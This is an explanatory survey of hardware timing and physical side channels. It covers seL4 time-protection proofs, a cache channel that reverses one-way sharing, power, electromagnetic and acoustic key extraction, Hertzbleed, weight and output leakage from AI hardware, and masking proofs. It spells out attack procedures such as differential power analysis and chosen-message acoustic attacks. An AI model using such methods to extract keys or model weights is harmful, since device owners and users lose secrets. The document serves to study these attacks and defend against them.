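All of this requires domains to take turns on a core. Flushing between turns cannot separate two domains that run on the same core at once, so the system must disable hardware multithreading or give all of a core's threads to one domain.

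### A model with caches and a clock

Sison and colleagues had to bring the missing hardware into the model before they could prove anything about these measures. Describing every cache and predictor would have been hopeless, because manufacturers deliberately leave such details unspecified. So the researchers grouped the hardware by how the kernel deals with it:

- *Flushable state* is everything that the kernel resets at a switch. The running domain can see all of it.
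- *Partitionable state* is everything that the kernel divides between domains. A domain can see its own part.
- The *clock* is a number, which only the running domain can read.

The model specifies very little about how a program changes this state. It allows the running domain's secrets to get into the flushable state, the domain's own part of the partitionable state, and the clock. At the switch, the flush overwrites the secrets in the flushable state, and the padding sets the clock to a value that doesn't depend on the secrets. Secrets can remain in the domain's part of the partitionable state because the next domain cannot see that part. Data that the kernel uses on behalf of every domain is an exception, and the kernel has to flush it separately.

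The researchers didn't need to model the spy's measurements, because if nothing the spy can observe contains a secret, no way of timing it will reveal one.

As with the current in the 2-tick circuit, allowing almost any behaviour is not enough for a proof. Buckley and colleagues therefore assume that the sequence of memory accesses depends only on state that the running domain can see. Otherwise, the spy's own accesses could vary with the Trojan's secret, and the proof would fail.

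Buckley and colleagues also assume that the time to flush the core depends only on the state inside the core. These assumptions form a contract between the hardware and the kernel, and someone has to check that a real chip meets it.

The sender in this work is a Trojan that leaks deliberately. Sison and colleagues chose this worst case because stopping a deliberate sender also stops accidental leaks through the same hardware.

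### Why the older property was too weak

The 2013 definition of security could not express the goal, so adding variables to the model was not enough. Sison and colleagues give the example of a web browser that handles passwords. The policy allows the browser to reach the network only through a trusted program that filters and encrypts its messages.

The older definition treats permission as all or nothing. If the browser may send information to the filter, then while the browser is running, the filter may learn anything the browser can observe. Once the model includes caches and a clock, the browser can observe those too, so the definition would allow the browser to signal to the filter through the cache, although the policy was meant to permit only ordinary messages. The filter might then pass the signal on to the network without its programmer knowing, for instance by taking longer to process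 some messages.

The new definition specifies which parts of the state may carry information from one domain to another, and when. For example, a policy can allow the browser to send the filter the contents of one area of memory only when the browser makes a particular request to the kernel, and forbid any flow through caches or timing. The filter may detect that the request happened, but not how many steps the browser took beforehand.

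Sison and colleagues proved that a generic operating system satisfies this definition. The proof covers any set of kernel requests if the system's designer shows that each request stays within its permitted channel and that the hardware meets the contract. The filter's own code must still be constant-time, or something equivalent, so that its timing doesn't carry signals.

### A one-way channel that also runs backwards

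Suppose a policy allows domain S to send data to domain T but forbids T from sending anything back. The obvious design is a page of memory that S can write and T can only read. In a model that contains only memory, information can flow through this page from S to T but not from T to S.

Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk from September 2026, explains how the cache creates a path in the other direction:

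1. S writes to the page, which brings its lines into a part of the outer cache that both domains now share.
2. T reads some of the page. Reading brings data into the cache, which can push other lines of the page out.
3. S accesses the page again and times each access. A slow access tells S that T has been reading.

The Trojan can send a number by reading that many lines. In measurements with an ordinary shared page, the spy's access times varied with the number of lines the Trojan had read.

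T never writes anything, so checking its permissions would reveal no violation. But sharing the page means sharing part of the cache, so the permitted flow to T creates the forbidden flow from T. An AI system could be in the same position if it is allowed to read a stream of data but not to influence the program that supplies it. Its reads alone could then invalidate a claim that it is confined.

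In *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, Sethu (2025) looked for ways to keep such a channel one-way. The safest way is to give S and T separate pages and have the kernel copy the data across when it switches from S to T. This closed the channel in tests but was slow. Sison puts the overhead at about 19% to 34% per page, which roughly reflects the worst-case copy time. The system could instead reserve some cache colours for shared memory, but typical Arm boards have only 16 colours, so this wastes space.

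Another option is to load the shared page into the cache in a fixed order at every switch, so that S always finds it in the same state. This still leaked information when the page had more lines than a section of the cache could hold, because the cache evicted lines apparently at random.

Ge had used the same technique, called prefetching, for data that all copies of the kernel share. While preparing their proof, Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads and writes can't reliably put a cache into a known state unless one knows how the cache chooses what to evict, which manufacturers generally don't publish. They could avoid the problem in seL4 because almost all the shared data can be divided between domains, and the kernel always uses the small remainder in the same way.

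A short signal from one domain to another can also leak information back to the sender. The kernel delivers the signal by writing to the receiver's memory, and the time this takes depends on what is in the receiver's part of the cache. Padding the operation hides its duration from the sender. But the addresses the kernel accesses depend on whether the receiver is ready, and these accesses leave traces in the core's caches, which the sender can probe as soon as it resumes.

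### Hardware that common chips lack

A kernel can flush only the state that the processor provides a way to flush. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* compares what Ge found on x86 and Arm processors with what Cheshire, a RISC-V research platform from ETH Zürich, now offers.

| What the kernel needs to do | x86 and Arm processors tested | Cheshire |
|---|---|---|
| Reset all the state inside the core | no instruction for many components, some of which software cannot switch off either | a single instruction, *fence.t* |
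| Wait until a fixed time | possible only in software, though this worked in tests | built into *fence.t* |
| Divide the outer cache | colouring, which gives equal parts in fixed positions | parts of varying sizes, each of which the kernel can flush separately |

On x86, software could not flush the core's innermost cache without also flushing every larger cache, which is too slow to do at every switch. An operating system therefore cannot close some timing channels on these chips, whatever has been proved about it.

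The missing features appear to require little extra chip area or time. Buckley and colleagues report that *fence.t* increased the area of an open-source RISC-V core by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing its data cache. Those results are for one core, and a larger processor has more state to reset. According to *Time Protection*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's project page, a company called PlanV will verify the circuit that implements *fence.t*, and a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add the instruction to the architecture. If it does, chip designers would have a standard to build to, which x86 and Arm lack.

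### What researchers had proved by September 2026

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces time protection. Besides the proof for a generic operating system, the researchers have a 2023 theorem that extends confidentiality to caches and time for any kernel that meets certain conditions. The main ones are that the kernel touches only memory belonging to the running domain, apart from shared kernel data, and that it switches between domains correctly.

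To check which memory the kernel touches, Buckley and colleagues first added a list of *touched addresses* to seL4's specification. The list contains every address the kernel might access during a domain's turn. It can include addresses the kernel never uses, as long as they belong to the right domain. The researchers therefore don't have to predict the exact order of accesses, which the compiler and processor can change.

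Reading memory now changed the state of the specification, because every read added an address to the list. Many of seL4's existing proofs depend on reads changing nothing. The list changed in more than 125 places, and more than 685 breakages remained after the researchers had repaired some. About 245 were in proofs about the kernel's basic invariants, 94 in proofs about access control and 346 in proofs about information flow. Sison expected more breakages at the lower levels.

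The new approach gives each domain a fixed set of allowed addresses instead of a growing list. The researchers then aim to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside the set. Reading memory no longer changes anything in the specification, and according to Sison's summary of the talk, this removes the main cause of the breakages. Nair began this part of the work in *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs*.

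As of September 2026, the researchers were still working on the specification's proof about references. They had connected the rest of the specification to the 2023 theorem.

They were also working on the C code, which uses some addresses that the specification doesn't mention. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove that a program accesses only one part of memory, given a second program that behaves identically and accesses only that part. Ordinary refinement doesn't answer this, because it compares what the programs compute, not which addresses they use.

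All these proofs cover only domains that never communicate. For one-way communication, the group was moving from colouring to Cheshire's divisible cache and adding padding to its flush operation. The group will verify the communication mechanisms later. The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with support from a German government agency.

Testing has revealed channels that a finished proof would still have to address. An appendix to Sethu's thesis describes three existing channels, which arise from competition for the display controller, drift in the timer, and the scheduler's data.

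The planned theorem also covers only a single core, and Buckley and colleagues exclude memory controllers and the connections that several cores share. They also exclude temperature, power, electromagnetic emissions and sound, reasoning that these generally require an attacker to be nearby. Heat would be difficult to add, because a kernel can neither divide it between domains nor flush it. If a Trojan computes heavily, the chip is still warm when the next domain starts, even if the kernel switches domains exactly on time.

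## Leakage through power, electromagnetic fields and sound

Attackers can now sometimes learn about a processor's energy use without being nearby, which weakens one argument for leaving power, radiation and sound out of the proofs. Some processors have let ordinary programs read their energy use, and on many processors energy use affects how long a program takes, which anyone can measure over a network.

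### Why current depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, and changing the bit means charging or discharging a small part of the circuit. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues (2021), in *PLATYPUS*, give the power this takes as

> *P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *F*

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuit, *V* the supply voltage, *F* the clock frequency, and *α* the probability that a voltage changes. The data affects *α*, because a bit that stays the same needs no charging. Chips also use power in other ways, but this term is much the largest. A circuit's power use therefore depends on its data unless someone has designed the circuit to prevent this.

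The changing current produces an electromagnetic field. It also makes the voltage regulator adjust to keep the processor's supply steady, and the currents inside the regulator make its coils and capacitors vibrate. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) traced the useful sound from laptops to these vibrations, which people sometimes hear as a faint whine.

Attackers rarely know a circuit well enough to calculate its current, so they use two approximations. In the *Hamming-weight* model, power rises with the number of 1s in a value. In the *Hamming-distance* model, it rises with the number of bits that change from one value to the next. If a register holds 7 (0111 in binary), replacing it with 8 (1000) changes all four bits but leaves only one 1. Replacing it with 15 (1111) changes one bit and leaves four 1s. The Hamming-distance model therefore predicts more power for 8, and the Hamming-weight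 model predicts more for 15.

On Intel processors, power consumption depends on both the number of 1s in the data and the number of bits that change between values, and the two effects add together. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) ran the same instructions in a loop on every core and changed only the data. Raising the number of 1s in each value from 0 to 64 increased power by up to 1.1 watts, from a base of about 26 watts. Changing more bits between values, with the number of 1s fixed, increased it by up to 0.75 watts. The position of the 1s also had a slight effect.

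### Predict, measure, correlate

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, measured a chip's current by putting a small resistor in its power line and recording the voltage across it. A recording of one operation is called a *trace*. A single trace of a typical smart card running DES encryption showed the 16 rounds of DES, and a closer view showed whether the program had taken a particular jump. If the jump depends on a key bit, the attacker can read the bit off the trace.

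Constant-time code removes such jumps, but the data still affects the current, usually too little to see in one trace. In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. *Differential power analysis* detects such effects by combining many traces.

In its last round, DES uses 48 key bits in eight groups of six. The attacker records the power trace and the encrypted output of many encryptions, and then tests a guess about one group:

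1. For each output, the attacker calculates what a certain bit inside the chip must have been if the guess is right.
2. The attacker puts the traces with a predicted 1 in one pile and those with a predicted 0 in another, and averages each pile.
3. The attacker subtracts one average from the other.

If the guess is right, the piles differ in that bit, so the result has a spike when the chip handles it. If the guess is wrong, the prediction is right only about half the time, the piles are nearly random, and the difference shrinks towards zero. Each group has 64 possible values, so the attacker tests 8 × 64 = 512 guesses instead of all 2<sup>48</sup> values of the 48 bits. The attacker then finds the remaining eight key bits by trying every value.

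In the correlation form of the attack, the attacker predicts an amount of power instead of a single bit. For each guess, the attacker computes the Hamming weight or distance of some value inside the chip and correlates these predictions with the measurements. The right guess should give the highest correlation, ρ. The attacker doesn't need to know how many watts each bit accounts for, only that more 1s or more changed bits tend to go with more power.

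Even a wrong guess produces some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√*N* for *N* measurements. Lipp and colleagues count a correlation as significant only if it reaches 4/√*N*. Rearranging this gives the number of measurements an attacker needs:

> *N* = 16/ρ²

When ρ = 0.01, the prediction accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variance in the measurements, and the attacker needs 160,000 measurements. A device that encrypts 1,000 messages a second produces that many in under three minutes.

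Halving the correlation quadruples the number of measurements needed, so noise slows a power attack but does not rule it out. Random delays have the same effect on a timing attack. Kocher and colleagues also suggested limiting how often a device uses the same key, by counting its uses or by changing the key after every transaction.

They extracted keys from almost 50 products. Their preferred remedy was for designers to state how much information a cryptographic system can leak and still be secure, and for reviewers to check that the finished device leaks no more. This is similar to a leakage contract, except that it limits the amount of information that escapes, and someone has to check the physical device against that limit.

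### Radio receivers and microphones

An attacker can measure a device's electromagnetic field without touching its power line. Kocher and colleagues noted that even a simple AM radio can pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices. Genkin and colleagues report that in 2015 they extracted RSA keys from PCs in a few seconds using cheap radio receivers. By contrast, according to Lipp and colleagues, an attack on the AES encryption instructions of an Intel i7 took 17 days of recording with an electromagnetic probe. An RSA decryption lasts long enough for a slow receiver to detect, while one AES encryption takes at most a few hundred cycles.

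Acoustic attacks rely on even slower signals. Ordinary microphones record up to about 20 kHz, while a processor runs through billions of cycles a second, so no microphone can pick out a single instruction. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2014), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, got around this by choosing messages that made one secret bit affect the sound for hundreds of milliseconds.

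Their target was GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. Like the RSA attack in *GoFetch*, this one compares chosen messages with one of the key's secret primes, *q*, and finds its bits one at a time, starting with the most significant. The attacker sends a number that starts with the known bits of *q*, continues with a 0, and ends in a long run of 1s. If the next bit of *q* is 1, this number is smaller than *q* and GnuPG leaves it unchanged. If the next bit is 0, the number is at least as large as *q*, so GnuPG reduces it to a shorter, random-looking number.

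GnuPG's multiplication method subtracts one half of a number from the other, which turns a long run of 1s into zeros. The program then skips steps for blocks that are zero. For the top bits of *q*, it does this about 129,000 times in one decryption, which changes the power use enough to alter the regulator's pitch. In one example, the strongest tone was at 35.2 kHz when the secret bit was 0 and at 38.1 kHz when it was 1.

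The attack recovered complete 4,096-bit keys in about an hour. It worked from 30 centimetres with an ordinary phone and from 4 metres with a microphone and parabolic reflector, or 10 metres when a person helped process the signal. The range varied a lot between laptops. The attacker also needs the victim's computer to decrypt messages the attacker has chosen, which an email add-on did automatically when they arrived.

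GnuPG's code was not constant-time, because it skipped zero blocks, and whether it did so depended on the secret. Constant-time arithmetic would have removed this amplification of the leak, but power use would still have depended on the data. GnuPG had also recently started to perform every multiplication, whether or not the key required it, to hide the key from a cache attack. This partial defence added multiplications that made the sound easier to analyse.

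Genkin and colleagues helped GnuPG's developers stop the key extraction in software by randomising messages before decryption, though some keys still sounded different from one another. They argue against leaving physical leakage entirely to hardware designers, because an attacker who controls the software's input can often amplify whatever leakage remains.

### Measurements on AI hardware

Power analysis works on neural networks for the same reason it works on DES. A network combines fixed secret numbers, its weights, with inputs the attacker may know, so the attacker can guess a weight, predict the power and compare the prediction with measurements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor (GPU). The attacker knew the network's structure, chose its inputs, and recorded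 about 15 million electromagnetic traces over ten days. By the rule above, that many traces are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.001.

AI chips do many calculations at once, and the ones an attacker isn't targeting act as noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that one earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator became harder when a filter had even two channels instead of one. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found a way to exploit some of this parallelism. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group often use the same weights, so predicting the whole group's power use works better than predicting one thread's.

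Horvath and colleagues placed a probe directly above a GPU chip and extracted weights from its Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The network they targeted had only two layers. In work they describe as exploratory, they also detected leakage from an RTX 4090 running a language model, at a distance of 100 centimetres and through glass. This shows that the electromagnetic field at that distance depends on the model's computation, but not that someone could use it to copy a large model's billions of weights.

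The clearest evidence about a model's *output* comes from an experiment on an ordinary processor. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with a billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5 and held a small loop antenna under the circuit board. For each word or part of a word it produces, the model first computes a list of 2,048 numbers and multiplies it by a table with one row for every item in its vocabulary. This multiplication took 22.5 milliseconds, long enough to record in detail.

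They first checked for leakage with a statistical test that compares the traces for different words at each point in time. This resembles the comparison of two runs in the definition of noninterference, with an antenna as the observer. The traces differed clearly, and a classifier then identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the model had produced.

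Another attack estimated the 2,048 numbers from the trace and multiplied them by the model's public table to score all 128,256 items in the vocabulary. When the correct word was not in the training data, it was among the 100 highest-scoring items in 67% of cases.

An eavesdropper on a real conversation would probably do worse, because the experimental conditions favoured the attack. The researchers recorded 2,415 traces for each of the 50 words and fixed the processor's clock speed. The main experiment used a single prompt that asked the model to say the word, and its training and test traces came from the same collection.

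The electromagnetic field around this computer changed with the AI's answer. If the field counts as part of what an observer can see, then the claim that the answer affects only one screen is false for this computer, and it hardly matters how well an eavesdropper could recover the answer from the field.

### An energy counter that programs could read

Processors track their own power use to stay within their limits. Intel's do this with a feature called RAPL, which counts the energy the chip has used, and until late 2020 Linux let any program read the count. Lipp and colleagues found that the count depended on which instructions ran and on the Hamming weight of their data. Software could therefore read a physical quantity that most models omit.

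The counter updates at most 20,000 times a second, far too slowly to measure a single encryption, so the researchers made the victim repeat the same encryption about 17 million times and used the total energy as one measurement. They attacked Intel's built-in AES instructions, which Intel designed to prevent timing and cache leaks. The code ran inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read.

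With little background noise, 2 million measurements revealed the full key in 26 hours. Under more realistic conditions, 16 million measurements took 277 hours and revealed 12 of the key's 16 bytes. The other 4 could then be found by trying every possibility.

These figures fit the rule for the number of measurements. In the quieter setting, the correlation for all 16 bytes together was 0.018. If each byte contributes equally, its correlation is a quarter of that, and the rule gives about 770,000 measurements. The researchers used between two and three times as many.

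The leak also depended on how the counter worked. One older processor came from a generation that estimated energy use from activity instead of measuring it, and its counter revealed which instructions ran but not the data they processed.

Intel responded by updating its processors' internal code so that the reported energy depends less on data when enclaves are in use, and Linux stopped ordinary programs from reading the counter. Both measures restrict access to the measurement but don't change the power use itself, so they would be enough if software had no other way to observe power.

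### Hertzbleed, link by link

Wang and colleagues showed that software can observe power with nothing but a clock. The path from data to time has four links:

1. *Data changes power.* Values with more 1s, or more changes between values, make the processor use more power.
2. *Power changes the clock frequency.* A busy processor first runs fast and then slows down to stay within its power limit. On one Intel chip running a simple loop, the frequency then alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at 4.3 when the data contained more 1s.
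3. *Frequency changes elapsed time.* A program that needs 4.3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 4.3 GHz and about 0.977 seconds at 4.4 GHz.
4. *Elapsed time reaches the network.* Anyone who sends the computer a request can time the reply.

The second link follows from the power formula. Once *P* has reached its limit, data that raises *α* forces the processor to lower *F* or *V*, and it lowers them together. The power then stays steady, and the frequency varies with the data instead.

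The effects of most programs' data average out over the milliseconds between frequency changes, so this attack, like the acoustic one, had to amplify the effect of the key. Wang and colleagues attacked SIKE, a method for establishing shared keys that was then a candidate for a US standard. They constructed messages that made the calculation produce a zero if a certain key bit differed from the one before it. Every later value in that part of the calculation was then also zero, so the processor used less power and ran faster.

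The attacker sent 300 such requests at once and timed the last reply. That reply took at most 660.2 milliseconds when the zeros appeared and at least 662.5 when they did not, a difference of about 0.3%. The attacker repeated each test 400 times and used the median. The attack recovered a complete 378-bit key from two constant-time implementations, Cloudflare's in 36 hours and Microsoft's in 89 hours.

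The attack works because equal numbers of cycles can take different amounts of time, contrary to what constant-time programming assumes. It doesn't disprove any theorem about constant-time code, since the program's branches and addresses were the same for every key and the attack doesn't require the number of cycles to differ. SIKE's security proof also still holds. SIKE rejects the attacker's messages as invalid, but only after the calculation whose duration reveals the key, much as in Lucky Thirteen.

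A leakage contract could include frequency, but it would be very restrictive. The frequency can depend on the data in nearly every instruction, so a sound contract would have to list all that data as leaked, and a program could then hardly compute on a secret. Wang and colleagues write that complete separation would require techniques such as fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. They consider it more realistic to use masking, which splits secrets into random shares, or to mix in other computations so that average power no longer reflects the secret.

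A program that sends data deliberately does not need such an amplifier. In another experiment, one program sent data by running instructions that drew more or less power, and a second program received it by reading the processor's frequency. This covert channel carried 30 bits a second with an error rate of 0.03%, enough to send a 128-bit key in about four seconds.

### Vendor responses and later attacks

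Intel said all its processors were affected, and AMD listed several of its own as affected. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither company planned to change its processors' internal code, but Intel published advice for programmers. The website doesn't call the behaviour a bug, since the processors are supposed to change frequency to save power.

Cloudflare and Microsoft added a check that rejects the attacker's messages before the vulnerable calculation, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively. This fixed SIKE but not the frequency channel. (SIKE itself has since gone out of use, because mathematicians found a way to break it that has nothing to do with leakage.)

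Users can also switch off the feature that lets a processor exceed its base frequency, which Intel calls Turbo Boost. In the researchers' tests, this kept the frequency constant but made the processor considerably slower. Whether it prevents the leak depends on the computer's power limits. In a statement quoted in BleepingComputer's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*, Intel said that the leak can occur whether Turbo Boost is on or off, because it happens when the processor slows down after reaching a limit on power or current.

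A follow-up in 2023 extended the attack to constant-time implementations of two other cryptographic methods, ECDSA and Classic McEliece. It also showed that a malicious web page could use frequency changes to read pixels from another site's page displayed inside it. Graphics processing can also affect the frequency, so the secret doesn't have to pass through the processor's main cores. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a version that targets lattice-based key exchange, the family that includes Kyber.

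Programmers still have no general rule for defending against this channel. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), a study of proposed signature methods, lists frequency changes among the leaks that constant-time programming doesn't cover. It says that whether to defend against them depends on the hardware and on how much security the program needs. That advice is reasonable for one program on a known machine, but developers of a widely used library cannot know what hardware it will run on.

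Other ways of saving power also leak secrets. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) uses the power spikes that occur when a program goes to sleep. These spikes reveal the secret random number used in an ECDSA signature, which lets an attacker calculate the signing key. The attack works on constant-time implementations on more than one processor architecture.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits a unit for AI calculations in the cores of recent Intel processors. The processor cuts the unit's power when it is idle, so the next calculation on it takes longer. With the clock fixed at 800 MHz, the delay was still about 9,000 cycles, or 11 microseconds, so holding the frequency constant doesn't prevent the leak. Unlike Hertzbleed, this leak changes the number of cycles. A proof at the level of clock cycles could therefore detect it, if the processor model records whether the unit has power.

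## Masking proofs and the circuit effects that break them

Programmers cannot stop a chip's power use from depending on its data, but they can randomize the data. Masking splits each secret into random shares, and the chip computes only on the shares. Researchers have proved that an attacker who reads a limited number of values inside a masked circuit learns nothing about the secret. Real masked devices have still leaked information about their secrets because one physical measurement can depend on several values at once.

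Masking proofs go back to *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003). Hardware defences such as shielding or extra capacitors work against particular side channels, so a designer has to predict how information will leak. Ishai and colleagues called undiscovered channels a "risk of the unknown" and looked for a defence that assumes only a limit on how much information leaks. If such a defence worked completely, modellers would no longer have to list every physical variable.

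### One secret bit in two shares

To mask a secret bit *s*, the device picks a random bit *a* and stores it along with *b* = *s* ⊕ *a*. XOR (⊕) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, so *s* = *a* ⊕ *b*. If *s* is 0, the shares *a* and *b* are 00 or 11, and if *s* is 1, they are 01 or 10. An attacker who reads only one share is equally likely to see 0 or 1, whatever the secret is.

Some operations are easy to do on shares. To invert *s*, the circuit inverts *a*. To XOR two secrets, it XORs their shares separately. The AND of *s* and a second secret *s*′ = *a*′ ⊕ *b*′ is harder, because it equals the XOR of four products, *aa*′, *ab*′, *ba*′ and *bb*′. If the circuit combined *ab*′ and *ba*′ directly, the result would always be 0 when both secrets are 0, but would be 1 half the time otherwise. The circuit therefore mixes in a fresh random bit *r* first:

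> first new share = *aa*′ ⊕ *r*
>
> second new share = *bb*′ ⊕ ((*r* ⊕ *ab*′) ⊕ *ba*′)

The two copies of *r* cancel when someone combines the new shares. Until then, every bit in the calculation either includes *r* or depends on at most one share of each secret, so no single bit reveals anything.

### The probing model

In the *probing model*, the attacker can read up to *t* wires of the circuit in each clock cycle and can choose different wires for the next. The name comes from attacks in which someone touches a chip's wires with fine needles. Equipment with more needles costs more, so *t* reflects the attacker's budget.

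Ishai and colleagues proved that their masked circuits reveal nothing to this attacker beyond the ordinary inputs and outputs. The proof constructs a simulator, a procedure that produces wire readings with exactly the right probabilities without access to the secrets. They split each bit into 2*t* + 1 shares. Simulating one wire takes at most two shares of each secret, so *t* wires take at most 2*t*. Any 2*t* of the shares are independent random bits, so the simulator can generate them at random. Later versions need only *t* + 1 shares, as in the two-share example. Masking makes the circuit larger, and its size grows with the square of *t*.

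This is noninterference for a system that uses randomness. The observer's readings vary from run to run, but their probabilities are the same for every secret. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that researchers commonly state masking security as noninterference, and that they now use automated tools because several handwritten proofs were flawed.

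Masked components that are secure separately can also leak when connected, as McLean found for other forms of noninterference. *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (Faust, Grosso and colleagues, 2018) attributes such failures mainly to too little fresh randomness between components. The usual remedy is *strong noninterference*, a stricter property under which the simulator needs input shares only to account for probes inside a component, not for probes on its outputs.

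### Overwriting one share with the other

Suppose a register holds *a*, and the next instruction writes *b* into it.

| Secret *s* | Old value *a* | New value *b* | Bits that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the secret, *s*. If the chip's power use follows the Hamming-distance model, one measurement of this write reveals *s*, apart from noise. The proof is still correct for the attacker it assumes, who reads one value at a time, because *a* and *b* are each random. But the current depends on the change from one value to the next.

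A masking scheme's strength is measured by its *order*, the largest number of intermediate values that an attacker can observe, whichever ones they choose, without learning anything about the secret. Coron, Giraud and colleagues (2012) showed in *Conversion of Security Proofs from One Leakage Model to Another* that a first-order attack can break a scheme proven second-order secure if the device leaks transitions.

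In *On the Cost of Lazy Engineering for Masked Software Implementations*, Balasch, Gierlichs and colleagues (2014) found that a proof of order *d* for values guarantees order *d*/2, rounded down, for transitions. Each transition depends on two values, so anything an attacker learns from *k* transitions could also be learned from 2*k* values. For XOR masking, no better guarantee is possible. With three shares, for example, an attacker can recover the secret from the transition between two shares and the value of the third, so the order falls from two to one.

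They tested the rule on part of AES encryption, running on a smart-card processor, and made little effort to avoid transitions. With two shares, 1,000 power traces showed a clear first-order leak. With three, 10,000 traces showed none, but the code took 1,168 cycles instead of 627. A second type of processor gave similar results.

One C version seemed to leak even with three shares. The compiler had turned a logical condition into a branch, which made the running time depend on the data, and the leak disappeared when Balasch and colleagues rewrote the routine. Masked code therefore still needs to run in constant time, even though an extra share can make up for leakage from transitions.

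### Glitches and coupling

Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may change several times within a clock cycle before it settles. These brief changes are called *glitches*. In the masked AND, *r* is supposed to hide *ab*′ before the circuit adds *ba*′. If *r* arrives late and its wire still carries a 0, the circuit briefly computes *ab*′ ⊕ *ba*′, which depends on the secrets. By the end of the cycle the wire has the correct, random value, so the leak doesn't appear in a model with one value per wire per cycle.

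Balasch and colleagues credit a 2005 paper by Mangard, Popp and Gammel, *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, with identifying glitches as a cause of leaks in masked hardware. Glitches can cause leaks even though the circuit computes every share correctly.

Neighbouring wires can also affect each other electrically, which is called *coupling*. The energy needed to switch one wire then depends on what its neighbour is doing. If the wires carry the shares *a* and *b*, the current can depend on both even though no gate combines them. Faust and colleagues listed coupling as a possible threat but noted that nobody had fully demonstrated an attack that exploits it.

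These effects limit the original hope of bounding how much a circuit leaks without knowing how it leaks. The probing model measures leakage by the number of wires probed, but one measurement of a transition or a glitch can reveal as much as probing several wires. A designer therefore needs to know something about the physics to choose *t*. A proof that an AI's output affects only a few variables of a world model would have a similar weakness if one real effect could combine several of those variables.

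### Stronger probes

Faust and colleagues repaired the model by letting each probe reveal more. In their *robust probing model*, a probe can cover two successive values, which accounts for transitions. To account for glitches, a probe on a wire also reveals everything that feeds into it, back to the last register, as *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) explains. Registers stop glitches because they pass on new values only at the clock tick. The probe covers every possible order of arrival, so the model is a sound overapproximation for glitches, and the prover doesn't have to know how long any signal takes.

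The masked AND from earlier fails in this model, because one probe on the second new share reveals *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′ and *r*. Faust and colleagues spread a slightly different calculation over two clock cycles. For two shares, it works like this:

> cycle 1: *u* = *r* ⊕ *ab*′ and *v* = *r* ⊕ *ba*′
>
> cycle 2: new shares *aa*′ ⊕ *u* and *bb*′ ⊕ *v*

Registers hold *u* and *v* between the cycles. A probe in the first cycle reveals *r* and one share of each secret. A probe in the second cycle reveals one share of each secret and either *u* or *v*, which *r* has made random. A single glitch can therefore no longer combine both shares of a secret.

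Experiments on a reprogrammable chip supported the design. According to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, it was at first the only one shown to be both secure and composable in the robust model. Designers had already built several other schemes to resist glitches, but without proofs that covered every number of shares, and Faust and colleagues report that some of these schemes were found to be flawed at higher numbers.

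### From exact probes to noisy measurements

Unlike a probe, a power measurement is noisy and depends slightly on everything the chip is doing. Prouff and Rivain modelled this in 2013 as *noisy leakage*, in which the attacker gets an imprecise reading of every intermediate value. *Masking Security Proofs* (2019) says that researchers often consider this model the closest to real devices, but that proofs in it are difficult, so most schemes have proofs only in the probing model.

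Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, showed that a probing proof can be enough. They measure noise by a number δ, which is how much a reading changes the probabilities of the possible values on average. It is 0 if the reading reveals nothing and close to 1 if it reveals almost everything. Their argument has three steps:

1. They replace each noisy reading with a lottery. The attacker gets the exact value with a probability of at most δ × *F*, where *F* is the number of possible values, and otherwise gets nothing. The attacker could recreate the noisy reading from the lottery's result, so the lottery reveals at least as much.
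2. If the lotteries are independent, the number of values the attacker wins is very unlikely to be more than twice the expected number.
3. If the attacker has won no more values than the masking can tolerate, the probing proof applies.

For *n* shares, the noise must be strong enough that δ is at most 1/((28*n* + 16) × *F*). The attacker's advantage over someone who sees only inputs and outputs is then at most the number of gates in the original circuit times *e*<sup>−*n*/12</sup>.

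For a circuit with 1,000 gates that operate on bytes, reducing the bound to one in a million requires 249 shares and a δ below about one in 1.8 million. Duc and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no meaningful bound for two, three or four shares. *Unifying Leakage Models on a Rényi Day* (Goudarzi, Martinelli and colleagues, 2019) lists the factor *F* among the limitations of this work and offers new proof strategies.

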